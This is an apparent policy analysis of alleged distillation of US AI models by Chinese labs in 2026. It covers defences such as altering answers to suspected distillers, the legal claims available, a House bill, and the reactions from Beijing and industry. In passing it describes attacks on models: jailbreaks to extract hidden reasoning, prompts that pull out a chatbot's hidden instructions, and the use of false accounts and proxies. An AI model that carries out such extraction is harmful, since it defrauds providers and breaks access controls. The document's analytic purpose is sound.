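Changing the style of answers is the least supported of the agencies' three suggestions. Jiang's strong paraphrasing did not protect the teacher model and made its answers 7% worse for honest users. Alternative but correct reasoning probably has a similar weakness, because a student model can learn from any method that works. It might learn less from an unusually roundabout method, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

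Of the alterations, showing shallower reasoning has the most evidence behind it. Student models generally learned less when researchers withheld or summarised the reasoning, though reinforcement learning later made up some of the difference. Providers can do this openly by giving every customer the same summaries, so these results don't show that secrecy is needed.

The agencies have a good answer to the objection that stronger alterations degrade a model's answers too much. The researchers mostly measure the harm as if every customer got altered answers, but the agencies want to alter only the answers sent to suspected distillers. A 20% loss of accuracy would be unacceptable for all of Claude's users but might be reasonable for accounts that several independent signs link to a campaign, although any innocent customers among them would suffer the full loss.

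Preventing distillation completely looks unrealistic, because an answer that explains something well to a person is usually good training data for a student model too. Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for narrow subjects such as hacking, where a provider can refuse to answer. Elsewhere, a better aim is to make distillation harder, though probably not by raising its price, since even twice as many tokens would be a small expense for a company of Moonshot's size.

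Accounts are harder to replace. A distiller who needs twice as many requests has to open more accounts or send more requests from each, and either gives the provider more to detect. Hartman and colleagues mention a method by Diao and colleagues that makes large pools of accounts less useful without harming individual answers. Similar prompts from different accounts share the same random choices, so the answers a distiller collects overlap more, while a person with one account sees no difference. Javaheri and colleagues also think the most promising defences would deal with groups of related requests. To use such a defence during a campaign, a provider would have to recognise in real time that requests from scattered accounts belong together.

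## Is distilling a US model without permission illegal?

Distilling a US model without permission usually breaks a contract, but whether it is also a crime depends mainly on how the distiller got access. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the six companies of violating the American providers' terms of use. In its April cable, quoted in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the State Department described efforts "to steal intellectual property from U.S. artificial intelligence labs". Theft of intellectual property is harder to prove than breach of contract, because the provider must show that it owns the right in question and not only that the customer broke a promise.

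The May 2026 Fudan commentary found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Lawyers therefore have to reason largely from older disputes. Many of these are about scraping, the automated collection of data from someone else's website.

### Contract

The providers' terms of use ban customers from using answers to develop competing models, and US courts generally enforce terms that a customer clicked to accept. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors use fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

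That sum wouldn't deter a company of Moonshot's size, and a provider that wanted more would have to prove its loss. If the lab paid for its tokens, the provider's loss is mainly future sales, and it would have to show that the distilled data, rather than the lab's own engineering, caused that loss.

A contract also binds only the parties that agreed to it. A lab that bought saved transcripts or sent its requests through a transfer station's accounts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could sue the station, or argue that the lab induced the station to break its agreement.

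Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim. In 2024 a California judge dismissed X's case against Bright Data, a scraping company, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. A distiller could argue that OpenAI is likewise trying to control text it doesn't own. The argument is weaker than it was for Bright Data, because OpenAI lets customers copy the text freely unless they use it to build a competitor.

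Collecting the money is probably the biggest obstacle. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign country's judgments if that country would recognise Chinese ones, and a court in Wuhan recognised a California judgment in 2017, in a small dispute over a share transfer. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce because both countries have joined the New York Convention on enforcing them. Alibaba has business in the United States that a court could reach, but most of the other accused companies have much less.

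A provider could also sue in China. Since October 2025, China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to obtain or use another's lawfully held data through fraud or by getting around technical controls. The same year, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against an app whose AI model was nearly identical to one that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, used for a visual effect. The court protected the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. Neither the statute nor the ruling deals specifically with training a model on another model's answers, and it would be awkward for an American company that refuses to serve China to sue there. Still, a lab that opened accounts under false names might have broken Chinese law as well as Anthropic's terms.

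### Copyright

Copyright is probably a provider's weakest claim. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Most answers from Claude or GPT are therefore not protected by copyright, unless they reproduce text or code that a person wrote.

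Providers also give customers whatever rights they might have in the output. OpenAI assigns all its rights "if any". Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received those rights. That argument helps only if Anthropic had any rights to withhold. Chinese law is more open to copyright in AI output but would not help Anthropic much either. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and awarded it to the user who had chosen the prompts and settings, not to the model's developer.

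Even with a valid copyright, the provider would have to show that the lab copied protected expression. A student model that learns to run the tests before changing the code has picked up a method, which copyright doesn't protect. The lab does copy whole answers when it stores them for training, but it could claim fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts have split on whether fair use covers AI training. In June 2025 a California judge accepted the defence for Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books. Four months earlier, a Delaware judge rejected it for Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on text derived from Westlaw, a competing service. Ross appealed. Its conduct looks a lot like distillation, but human editors wrote the Westlaw text, so the ruling doesn't solve the authorship problem.

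### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US law forbids acquiring one by improper means, which include misrepresentation, but expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product works by studying it. A lab that distills a model would call this reverse engineering, since the lab asks a public service questions and learns from the replies.

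The best precedent for the providers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Anyone could get a free life insurance quote from Compulife's database on the web, but a hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of liability. A provider could make the same argument about someone who collects millions of its model's answers. However, the collected quotes reproduced part of Compulife's secret database, whereas no number of Claude's answers reproduces Claude's parameters.

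The hidden chain of thought, which the accused labs allegedly used jailbreaks to get, is a better candidate for a trade secret. OpenEvidence, an American company with a medical chatbot, made a related claim in a 2025 lawsuit against a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical. It alleged Pathway had used a doctor's credentials to get access and then written prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Those instructions are a short, identifiable text. It would be harder to describe millions of separate reasoning traces as one secret, or to show that each was valuable.

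Trade secret theft can also be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act. The more serious offence requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The agencies' claim that Beijing was likely aware of the distillation wouldn't establish what the labs intended. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets is a novel question. That uncertainty also affects sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which punishes significant trade secret theft by foreigners.

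### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, forbids using a computer without authorisation or beyond what one's authorisation covers. Using authorised access for a bad purpose doesn't by itself violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for money, because he was entitled to use that database. By this logic, a customer who is allowed to use Claude and trains a competitor on its answers has broken the terms of use but has probably not committed a computer crime.

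The case is stronger once the provider has shut the customer out. Facebook wrote to a company called Power Ventures, ordering it to stop collecting data, and blocked its network address. Power Ventures carried on from other addresses, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that this access was unauthorised. A lab that opens new accounts hours after Anthropic bans its old ones behaves much the same way. But Facebook had written to a named company, while a provider that bans an anonymous account may not have warned any particular company to stay away. A provider that expects to sue would do well to write to the lab first. Just Security suggests this statute may be a more direct fit than trade secret law, given the alleged use of fraudulent credentials.

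Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. A distiller that uses false identities could be committing it from the first request. The distiller might answer that it paid full price and cheated nobody, but the Supreme Court made that defence harder in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). It upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win painting work for Pennsylvania's transport department, even though he didn't set out to cause the department a loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the distiller obtained property, and it isn't clear that a model's answers qualify.

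Most of these difficulties don't arise when the cards or API keys are stolen. Using someone else's key without permission is unauthorised access under almost any reading of the law, and specific federal offences cover stolen payment details and account codes. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI's models through a relay and resold the access to people making harmful images. A court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A similar order could disrupt a transfer station without any arrests. Convicting a lab for a station's thefts would be much harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that the lab's staff knew about them.

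### The same training, different answers

Whether distillation is legal depends on whether the lab had permission and how it got its data. The easiest case is an open-weight model with a permissive licence, such as gpt-oss-20b. Other open-weight licences can be more restrictive. Until 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade using their output to improve other companies' language models.

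American companies rely on such permissions too. Fudan describes how Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, until developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its software's responses. The omission was embarrassing and could have mattered under the Kimi licence, which asks very large commercial users to display the model's name. But Cursor did not have to get around anyone's controls to use the model.

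The table compares how strong a provider's claims against the lab would be. It leaves out copyright, which is weak in every row.

| How the lab got its data | Contract | Trade secrets | Computer access and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model whose licence allows it | None | None | None |
| Paid account in the lab's own name | Strong | Weak, unless the lab extracted hidden reasoning | Weak |
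| False names, after the provider has banned the lab | Strong | Better, because of the deception | Arguable |
| Stolen card or API key | Strong if the lab accepted the terms | Better, because of the deception | Strong |
| Transcripts bought from a reseller | Often none against the lab | Depends on what the lab knew | Weak, unless the lab knew of a crime |

The second row mostly describes American distillers. xAI could open an OpenAI account in its own name, so it probably risked only a contract claim by distilling OpenAI's models. A Chinese lab normally has to disguise its location to get access, so the regional bans are a large part of why the same training could involve fraud as well as a breach of contract.

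### Export controls and sanctions

The government can act against a lab without winning any of these arguments in court. Export controls cover chips, software and technical information, but not normally a chatbot's answers, because the Commerce Department has generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service rather than an export. But the department's restrictions on Fable 5 in June showed that it can control access to a model when it chooses.

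The Entity List is the more common tool. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to a listed company. Commerce can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. Just Security argues that the public record appears to meet this low standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

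One of the six companies, Z.AI, is already on the list. Commerce added it in January 2025, under its former name Zhipu AI, for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI still released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later, and the listing doesn't stop anyone from sending a question to Claude. Companies can also rent American chips abroad. Just Security reports that some listed Chinese firms set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule to cover subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 under the trade truce with China.

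Blocking sanctions would be much more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to do business with it. An existing order on malicious cyber activity, Executive Order 13694, might already cover distillation. Just Security prefers a new order, under which the government would first bar US cloud companies from renting computing power for AI training to the listed labs, and would sanction individual engineers and proxy operators. It would impose blocking sanctions on the labs themselves only if they kept distilling US models.

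The president can't use IEEPA to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", an exception that could matter a great deal for open-weight models. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Moonshot or its American users could argue that published parameters are informational material too. Sanctions would probably stop Americans from paying Moonshot but might not stop them from running a copy of Kimi K3.

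Two other lists cover companies with military links, but adding a company to either would require evidence about its links or sector, not about distillation. One restricts American investment in companies from China's defence and surveillance sectors. Being listed would hurt MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The other, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, limits military purchasing from listed companies. Members of Congress asked in December 2025 for DeepSeek to be added to it.

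### The bills before Congress

Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the US House on 15 April. The bill would define a "model extraction attack" and have the government identify the attackers, publish their names and consider penalties, but it would not create a new crime or a right to sue.

The bill's definition covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the distiller also does at least one of three things:

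- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and coordination, their concentration on particular abilities, or their timing relative to the development of another model. Training that complies with the provider's terms would be exempt. Distilling gpt-oss-20b would also be exempt, because the bill protects only closed models. Only foreign distillers could be penalised, which excludes xAI. The bill would also cover foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts, such as transfer stations, but not services that only help people in China reach the open internet.

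The third condition is the most contentious because whether someone may face federal sanctions would depend on a private company's terms. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports objections that these terms vary between companies and can change often. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That narrower definition would still cover most of what the agencies allege.

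Under the bill, the State Department would lead an assessment within 180 days of enactment and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The department couldn't publish a provider's confidential information without permission, so the public might see a company's name without any of the evidence against it. 何's article reports a proposal to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

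The penalties are less automatic than the bill's title suggests. A government committee would have to vote within 210 days on adding offenders to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the initial assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover about a month of conduct. The president could, but wouldn't have to, impose IEEPA blocking sanctions, including for earlier attacks. Since the government can already use both powers, the bill would mainly add a definition, deadlines and public pressure to act. It would also include half-owned affiliates in the Entity List review, which would partly make up for the suspended rule. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to a hawkish Washington think tank, endorsed the bill, saying it would close a loophole that lets China avoid the chip controls.

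The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 without objection on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to 何. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at about $35 million through 2031. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the annual defence bill, through which smaller bills often become law. The revision put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the list.

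*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal that followed in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act from Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. If Congress passed both bills, the definition used for sanctions could differ from the one a provider uses for its defences.

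H.R. 8283 was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

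## How did China and others respond, and what followed?

China's government responded within a day, mostly defending distillation as a practice and saying almost nothing about the six companies. By early December 2026, there were no reports that Washington had imposed sanctions or new trade restrictions on any of the six over distillation. Some of them still had a difficult autumn, mainly because of a new rule on renting American chips and stronger defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

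### What Beijing said

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations, and two ministries in Beijing replied on 9 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She attributed Chinese progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries should work together more.

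The Ministry of Commerce gave a much longer reply, which the newsletter Sinocism (2026) translated in full. A spokesperson said the charge of industrial-scale distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". The ministry called distillation a neutral method by which models everywhere learn from one another, and said it helps spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. It accused Washington of a double standard and of using its security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few companies.

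The ministry also called the broad geographic restrictions in the American companies' terms of use unfair, and suspected the agencies of trying to lend them official support. This is the closest either ministry came to addressing the agencies' case, which depends heavily on Chinese labs having evaded those restrictions, but the ministry didn't discuss whether anyone had broken them. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the English summary from the state news agency Xinhua, leaves out the complaint, so many foreign readers will not have seen it.

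The ministry said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese AI companies. It didn't threaten to retaliate for the advisory itself, and it offered to discuss the subject in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold.

#### What the replies leave out

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that Mao did not address the allegations about particular companies or the agencies' account of how the labs routed requests and shared subscriptions. The commerce ministry's statement did not address them either. Officials may not know how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and denying details that the NSA might be able to prove would be risky.

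Still, the ministries could have challenged the advisory in two sentences by pointing out that the dates in the agencies' list for DeepSeek don't fit. They may not have looked closely, or they may have wanted to avoid arguing over details when they could lose on other points.

The ministry's claim that the accusations have no factual basis is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese researchers have published. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the full Reuters report on more than 300 Chinese documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write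 plans for teams of AI agents and training a smaller model on those plans.

These papers prove that Alibaba has trained models on American outputs, but not that it collected millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. The researchers published their methods openly, and OpenAI's terms have exceptions, so some of this work may have been within the rules. The government documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into Chinese factories but include no instruction to distil American models. Beijing therefore very likely knew that its companies used the technique, but the documents are much weaker evidence that officials knew of false names and proxies.

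In private, Chinese officials had been more flexible. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, as it later did in public, but said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft, though it made no concrete commitment. The law on whether distillation is theft is unsettled, so the offer would have required little of Beijing.

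### The double-standard argument

The commerce ministry's main comparison is with American companies that distil Chinese models, and at least two have done so. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. The chipmaker Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025 partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, as it disclosed in its technical report.

DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows people to use its outputs to train other models, so Nvidia didn't need a false name or a proxy and had no DeepSeek rule to break. Giving a model away doesn't entitle a company to use a competitor's model on the same terms, so the comparison with Nvidia doesn't show a double standard. It does show that distillation itself can't be the offence, which the agencies had already conceded.

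American labs that distil one another are a better example. Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, yet the agencies mention xAI's Grok only as a target. They could answer that xAI didn't need to hide which country it was in, that nobody has alleged it ran a campaign on the same scale, and that a foreign rival matters to national security in a way that a domestic one doesn't. The last point is a reasonable basis for the NSA to care more about Moonshot, but it doesn't justify calling a breach of terms malicious in one case and ignoring the same breach in the other.

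The ministry didn't raise the awkward comparison with how the American labs got their own training data. CyberScoop reports that artists, authors and media organisations are suing frontier AI companies for allegedly training on their work without permission. Washington's answer, according to The Next Web, is that the Chinese labs circumvented access controls, whereas the American labs scraped the open web. The Next Web considers this a real distinction, but a narrower one than the agencies' language suggests.

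The distinction also doesn't always favour the American side. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion. The same year, the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly breaking its user agreement by collecting users' posts for training. Reddit claimed that Anthropic's software had returned more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped, which Anthropic disputed. Apart from the false identities, Reddit's accusation closely resembles Anthropic's against the Chinese labs. In both cases, a company is accused of breaking a website's terms, carrying on after being told to stop, and training a commercial model on what it took.

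The charge of a double standard seems fair on unlicensed training, even though a government has more reason to step in when the victim has no good legal remedy. The authors got their money through an American court, while Anthropic would have great trouble collecting anything from Moonshot. But Trump said in July 2025 that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. His administration has therefore been relaxed about unlicensed training when American companies do it and severe when Chinese companies do it to them.

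It is still a poor defence of the accused companies. What Anthropic did with pirated books has no bearing on whether DeepSeek opened accounts under false names. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions is also weak, because China's own internet filters block ChatGPT. But the ministry has a point about how the agencies use those restrictions. Anthropic chose to exclude Chinese-owned companies worldwide, and the agencies then treated evading that exclusion as a sign of malice.

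### American companies on both sides

American technology companies had split over distillation before the advisory. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter on 24 July with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. This was two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. The signatories described distillation as an essential technique for evaluating and improving models, in an open-source tradition going back to the 1980s. They urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised data collection, and to address the latter with targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions.

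The signatories had interests to protect, as did OpenAI and Anthropic on the other side. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware to anyone who trains or runs models, so they benefit from having many developers. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training. Microsoft also had ties to the other side, as an investor in OpenAI and a founder of the Frontier Model Forum.

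The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The signatories didn't defend fraudulent accounts, and the agencies didn't propose restricting distillation in general. Both camps could support a rule against using deception to collect a closed model's outputs. They would disagree about a broader rule, such as one that punished any breach of a provider's terms, because it might put Meta's and Nvidia's own practices under suspicion.

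The nearly 200 American start-ups that the commerce ministry cited in July argued that losing Chinese open models would make American companies less competitive, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Beijing cites the start-ups as allies in the dispute, but they were defending their own access to the models. They could believe everything in the advisory and still hold this view, because a small company that builds on Kimi for its low price would lose the same amount however Moonshot had trained it.

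After the advisory, Anthropic and OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of extracting their models' reasoning. Anthropic did so in its September report. OpenAI linked Moonshot to the campaign it had detected in July, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The two accusations make the general charge against Moonshot stronger than it was on 8 September, but neither disclosure confirms that the company trained K3 on Fable 5.

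A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That is probably part of the explanation, but a claim for breach of contract or fraud wouldn't need such a definition. The difficulty of collecting damages from a company in Beijing must also discourage lawsuits, and lobbying let the labs make their case without handing over their evidence for the other side to examine.

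Chinese commentators expected further sanctions. Chen and Li quote Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who saw the advisory as an attempt to manufacture a justification for them. Three months later, no further sanctions had followed. Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The published text does contain almost none, but their newspaper offered none for China's denial either.

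### The quiet from allied governments

The agencies called for a response that included "allied nations", as CyberScoop reports, but no ally signed the advisory. In August 2025, agencies from twelve other countries had joined an American advisory on Chinese state-backed hacking of telecommunications networks. Allies may not have had time to check the claims about K3, which was less than two months old, or they may have seen the matter as a commercial dispute between American and Chinese companies. The telecommunications hacking also threatened those countries directly, while most of them have no frontier lab to protect from distillation.

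The Next Web noted in its report on China's reply that no European regulator had commented, and none has made a prominent statement since. European companies and public bodies use both DeepSeek's models and the American ones it allegedly distilled. If they took the accusation seriously, they would have to ask whether to keep buying or running the Chinese models, but they have a financial reason not to ask, because Chinese open-weight models have been undercutting American prices for two years. The Next Web suggests that the advisory also has a commercial effect, whatever the agencies intended, because it presents this price advantage as the proceeds of theft.

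Some allies were uneasy about American policy too. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from 9 September that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were going along with their government's AI protectionism. The story is not about distillation, and the Global Times had an obvious interest in repeating it. But a government worried about losing access to American models has less reason to help Washington restrict others' access.

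### What Washington did next

A lot happened in US–China technology policy that autumn, and it is easy to credit the advisory with too much of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection to the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Two Chinese ministries reject the accusations | Direct reply |
| 10 September | Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs | Probably little, since Anthropic had investigated them for months |
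| Late September | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an alert channel | None reported |
| 30 September | OpenAI describes a distillation campaign | Fits the agencies' call to share intelligence, but OpenAI had tracked the campaign since July |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI make hidden reasoning harder to extract | Possible encouragement, though both had their own commercial reasons |
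| 19 November | US rule on renting American chips abroad takes effect | None stated |

#### No reported sanctions

The agencies had published the kind of accusation that could support an Entity List decision, but no such decision seems to have followed. There were also no reports of a new procurement ban or a public investigation of the six companies over distillation. The main bill in Congress had not become law.

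*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of US agencies had already approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. A lack of legal grounds was therefore probably not the main obstacle, at least for DeepSeek. If diplomacy was the reason for the delay, another document about DeepSeek's conduct would not change much, especially with two Trump–Xi meetings ahead.

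By June the Pentagon had put Alibaba, one of the accused companies, on its list of "Chinese military companies", a label the company strongly rejected, according to Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. This restriction came three months before the advisory and concerned alleged military links.

#### The chip rule

The most serious new American measure targeted computing power. Chinese companies can't buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires an export licence to supply American chips to a data centre abroad if it gives customers from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100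 chips, or 330 of the newer B200.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 give an idea of how tight this is. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same rated speed as H100s for this kind of work. On 750 chips it would take

$$\frac{2{,}664{,}000}{750} \approx 3{,}550 \text{ hours},$$

or about five months. A lab could therefore still train a model of V3's kind in one foreign data centre without the centre exceeding the limit, if it had no other Chinese customers. But V3 dates from 2024, and a lab that wants to compete at the end of 2026 needs a good deal more.

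The rule covers Chinese companies whether or not they have ever sent a request to Claude, so it makes little sense as a punishment for distillation. The Associated Press connects it with Huang's resignation from Nvidia, which came before the rule and followed a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Policymakers had also complained for some time that renting was a loophole. The advisory may have strengthened the case for a tougher policy, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

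Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and a lab with plenty of rented chips can partly make up for the loss of Claude's answers by doing more reinforcement learning of its own. Restricting both distillation and access to chips should therefore hurt more than the two restrictions would separately.

#### The summits

Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September and again in Shenzhen in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the main result of the first meeting was a regular dialogue, which was due to convene by November. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to China's account, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

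Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing models and a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government announced any agreement about distillation, although on the eve of the meeting Reuters had called it a source of friction, and the commerce ministry had offered to discuss it. They may have discussed it privately, given that the July conversation in Chengdu stayed out of the news for four months.

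The advisory evidently didn't stop the two governments from agreeing on other AI matters. China seems to have taken no countermeasures in response. That is consistent with the ministry's conditional threat, since Washington had not penalised anyone for distillation.

### Did the accused companies suffer?

There is no clear sign that the advisory hurt Moonshot's or Alibaba's releases or sales. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Both companies must have done much of the work before 8 September, so these releases show only that the accusation didn't make them hold back finished products.

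Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the July–September quarter, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), Chan reports. This is weak evidence too, because the quarter included only about three weeks after the advisory, and much of the revenue comes from customers in China, who are unlikely to stop buying because of an NSA warning. Alibaba's share price fell for ten trading days in a row up to 19 November, but the decline began two months after the advisory, and 황 (2026), in *[홍콩 특징주] 알리바바, 미국 AI 칩 규제 강화 속 10일 연속 하락*, discusses it alongside the new limits on chips and the company's upcoming results.

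Foreign use of Chinese models was very high just before the advisory. In the week of 31 August to 6 September, according to Chen and Li, developers on the aggregator OpenRouter used Chinese models more than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row, and four of the five most-used models in the world were Chinese. The figures end two days before the advisory was published, so they provide a baseline but don't show its effect. The baseline is limited because the top model came from Tencent, which the agencies don't accuse, and because OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch models easily and care about price.

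#### Signs that the defences are working

A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), gives better evidence of harm. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI hoped to finish the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push it into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it based on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

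Moonshot had also slowed down, and Constantin reports that a person familiar with the company blamed safeguards against distillation. Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule than Z.AI, because it rents computing power abroad for training, while Z.AI has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot lost all its foreign capacity, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

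These accounts also support the original accusation, because safeguards against distillation can only slow down a lab that is distilling or trying to. The sources are anonymous, and someone close to a delayed project might prefer to blame American obstruction rather than problems with the model. But they had no obvious reason to invent an admission that supports Washington's case, and their accounts make the commerce ministry's flat denial look weaker. Two other people familiar with Chinese developers disputed a US official's view that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. They told Reuters it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

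It is hard to tell how much the advisory contributed to the defences. Anthropic was already strengthening its protections in February, and both companies had plenty of reason to act without the NSA's encouragement. The measures they announced in the autumn mostly protect hidden reasoning. The agencies also advised providers to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A provider that did this would have good reason not to announce it, so outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the delays.

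Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions Reuters' source described as attractive substitutes. One would expect this if only some providers raise their defences. The distillation may not always be against the rules, because Meta publishes the parameters of some of its models, and Moonshot could run one of those on its own computers, subject to the licence. The source didn't specify which models Moonshot was using.

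Reuters' source says that Moonshot has only now begun to distil Google's models, but the agencies list several versions of Gemini among the models it allegedly distilled from about mid-2025 onwards. Moonshot may have used Gemini a little before and now rely on it heavily. Or the agencies' list may include models that Moonshot had access to but didn't train on, which would also help to explain why gpt-oss-20b is listed.
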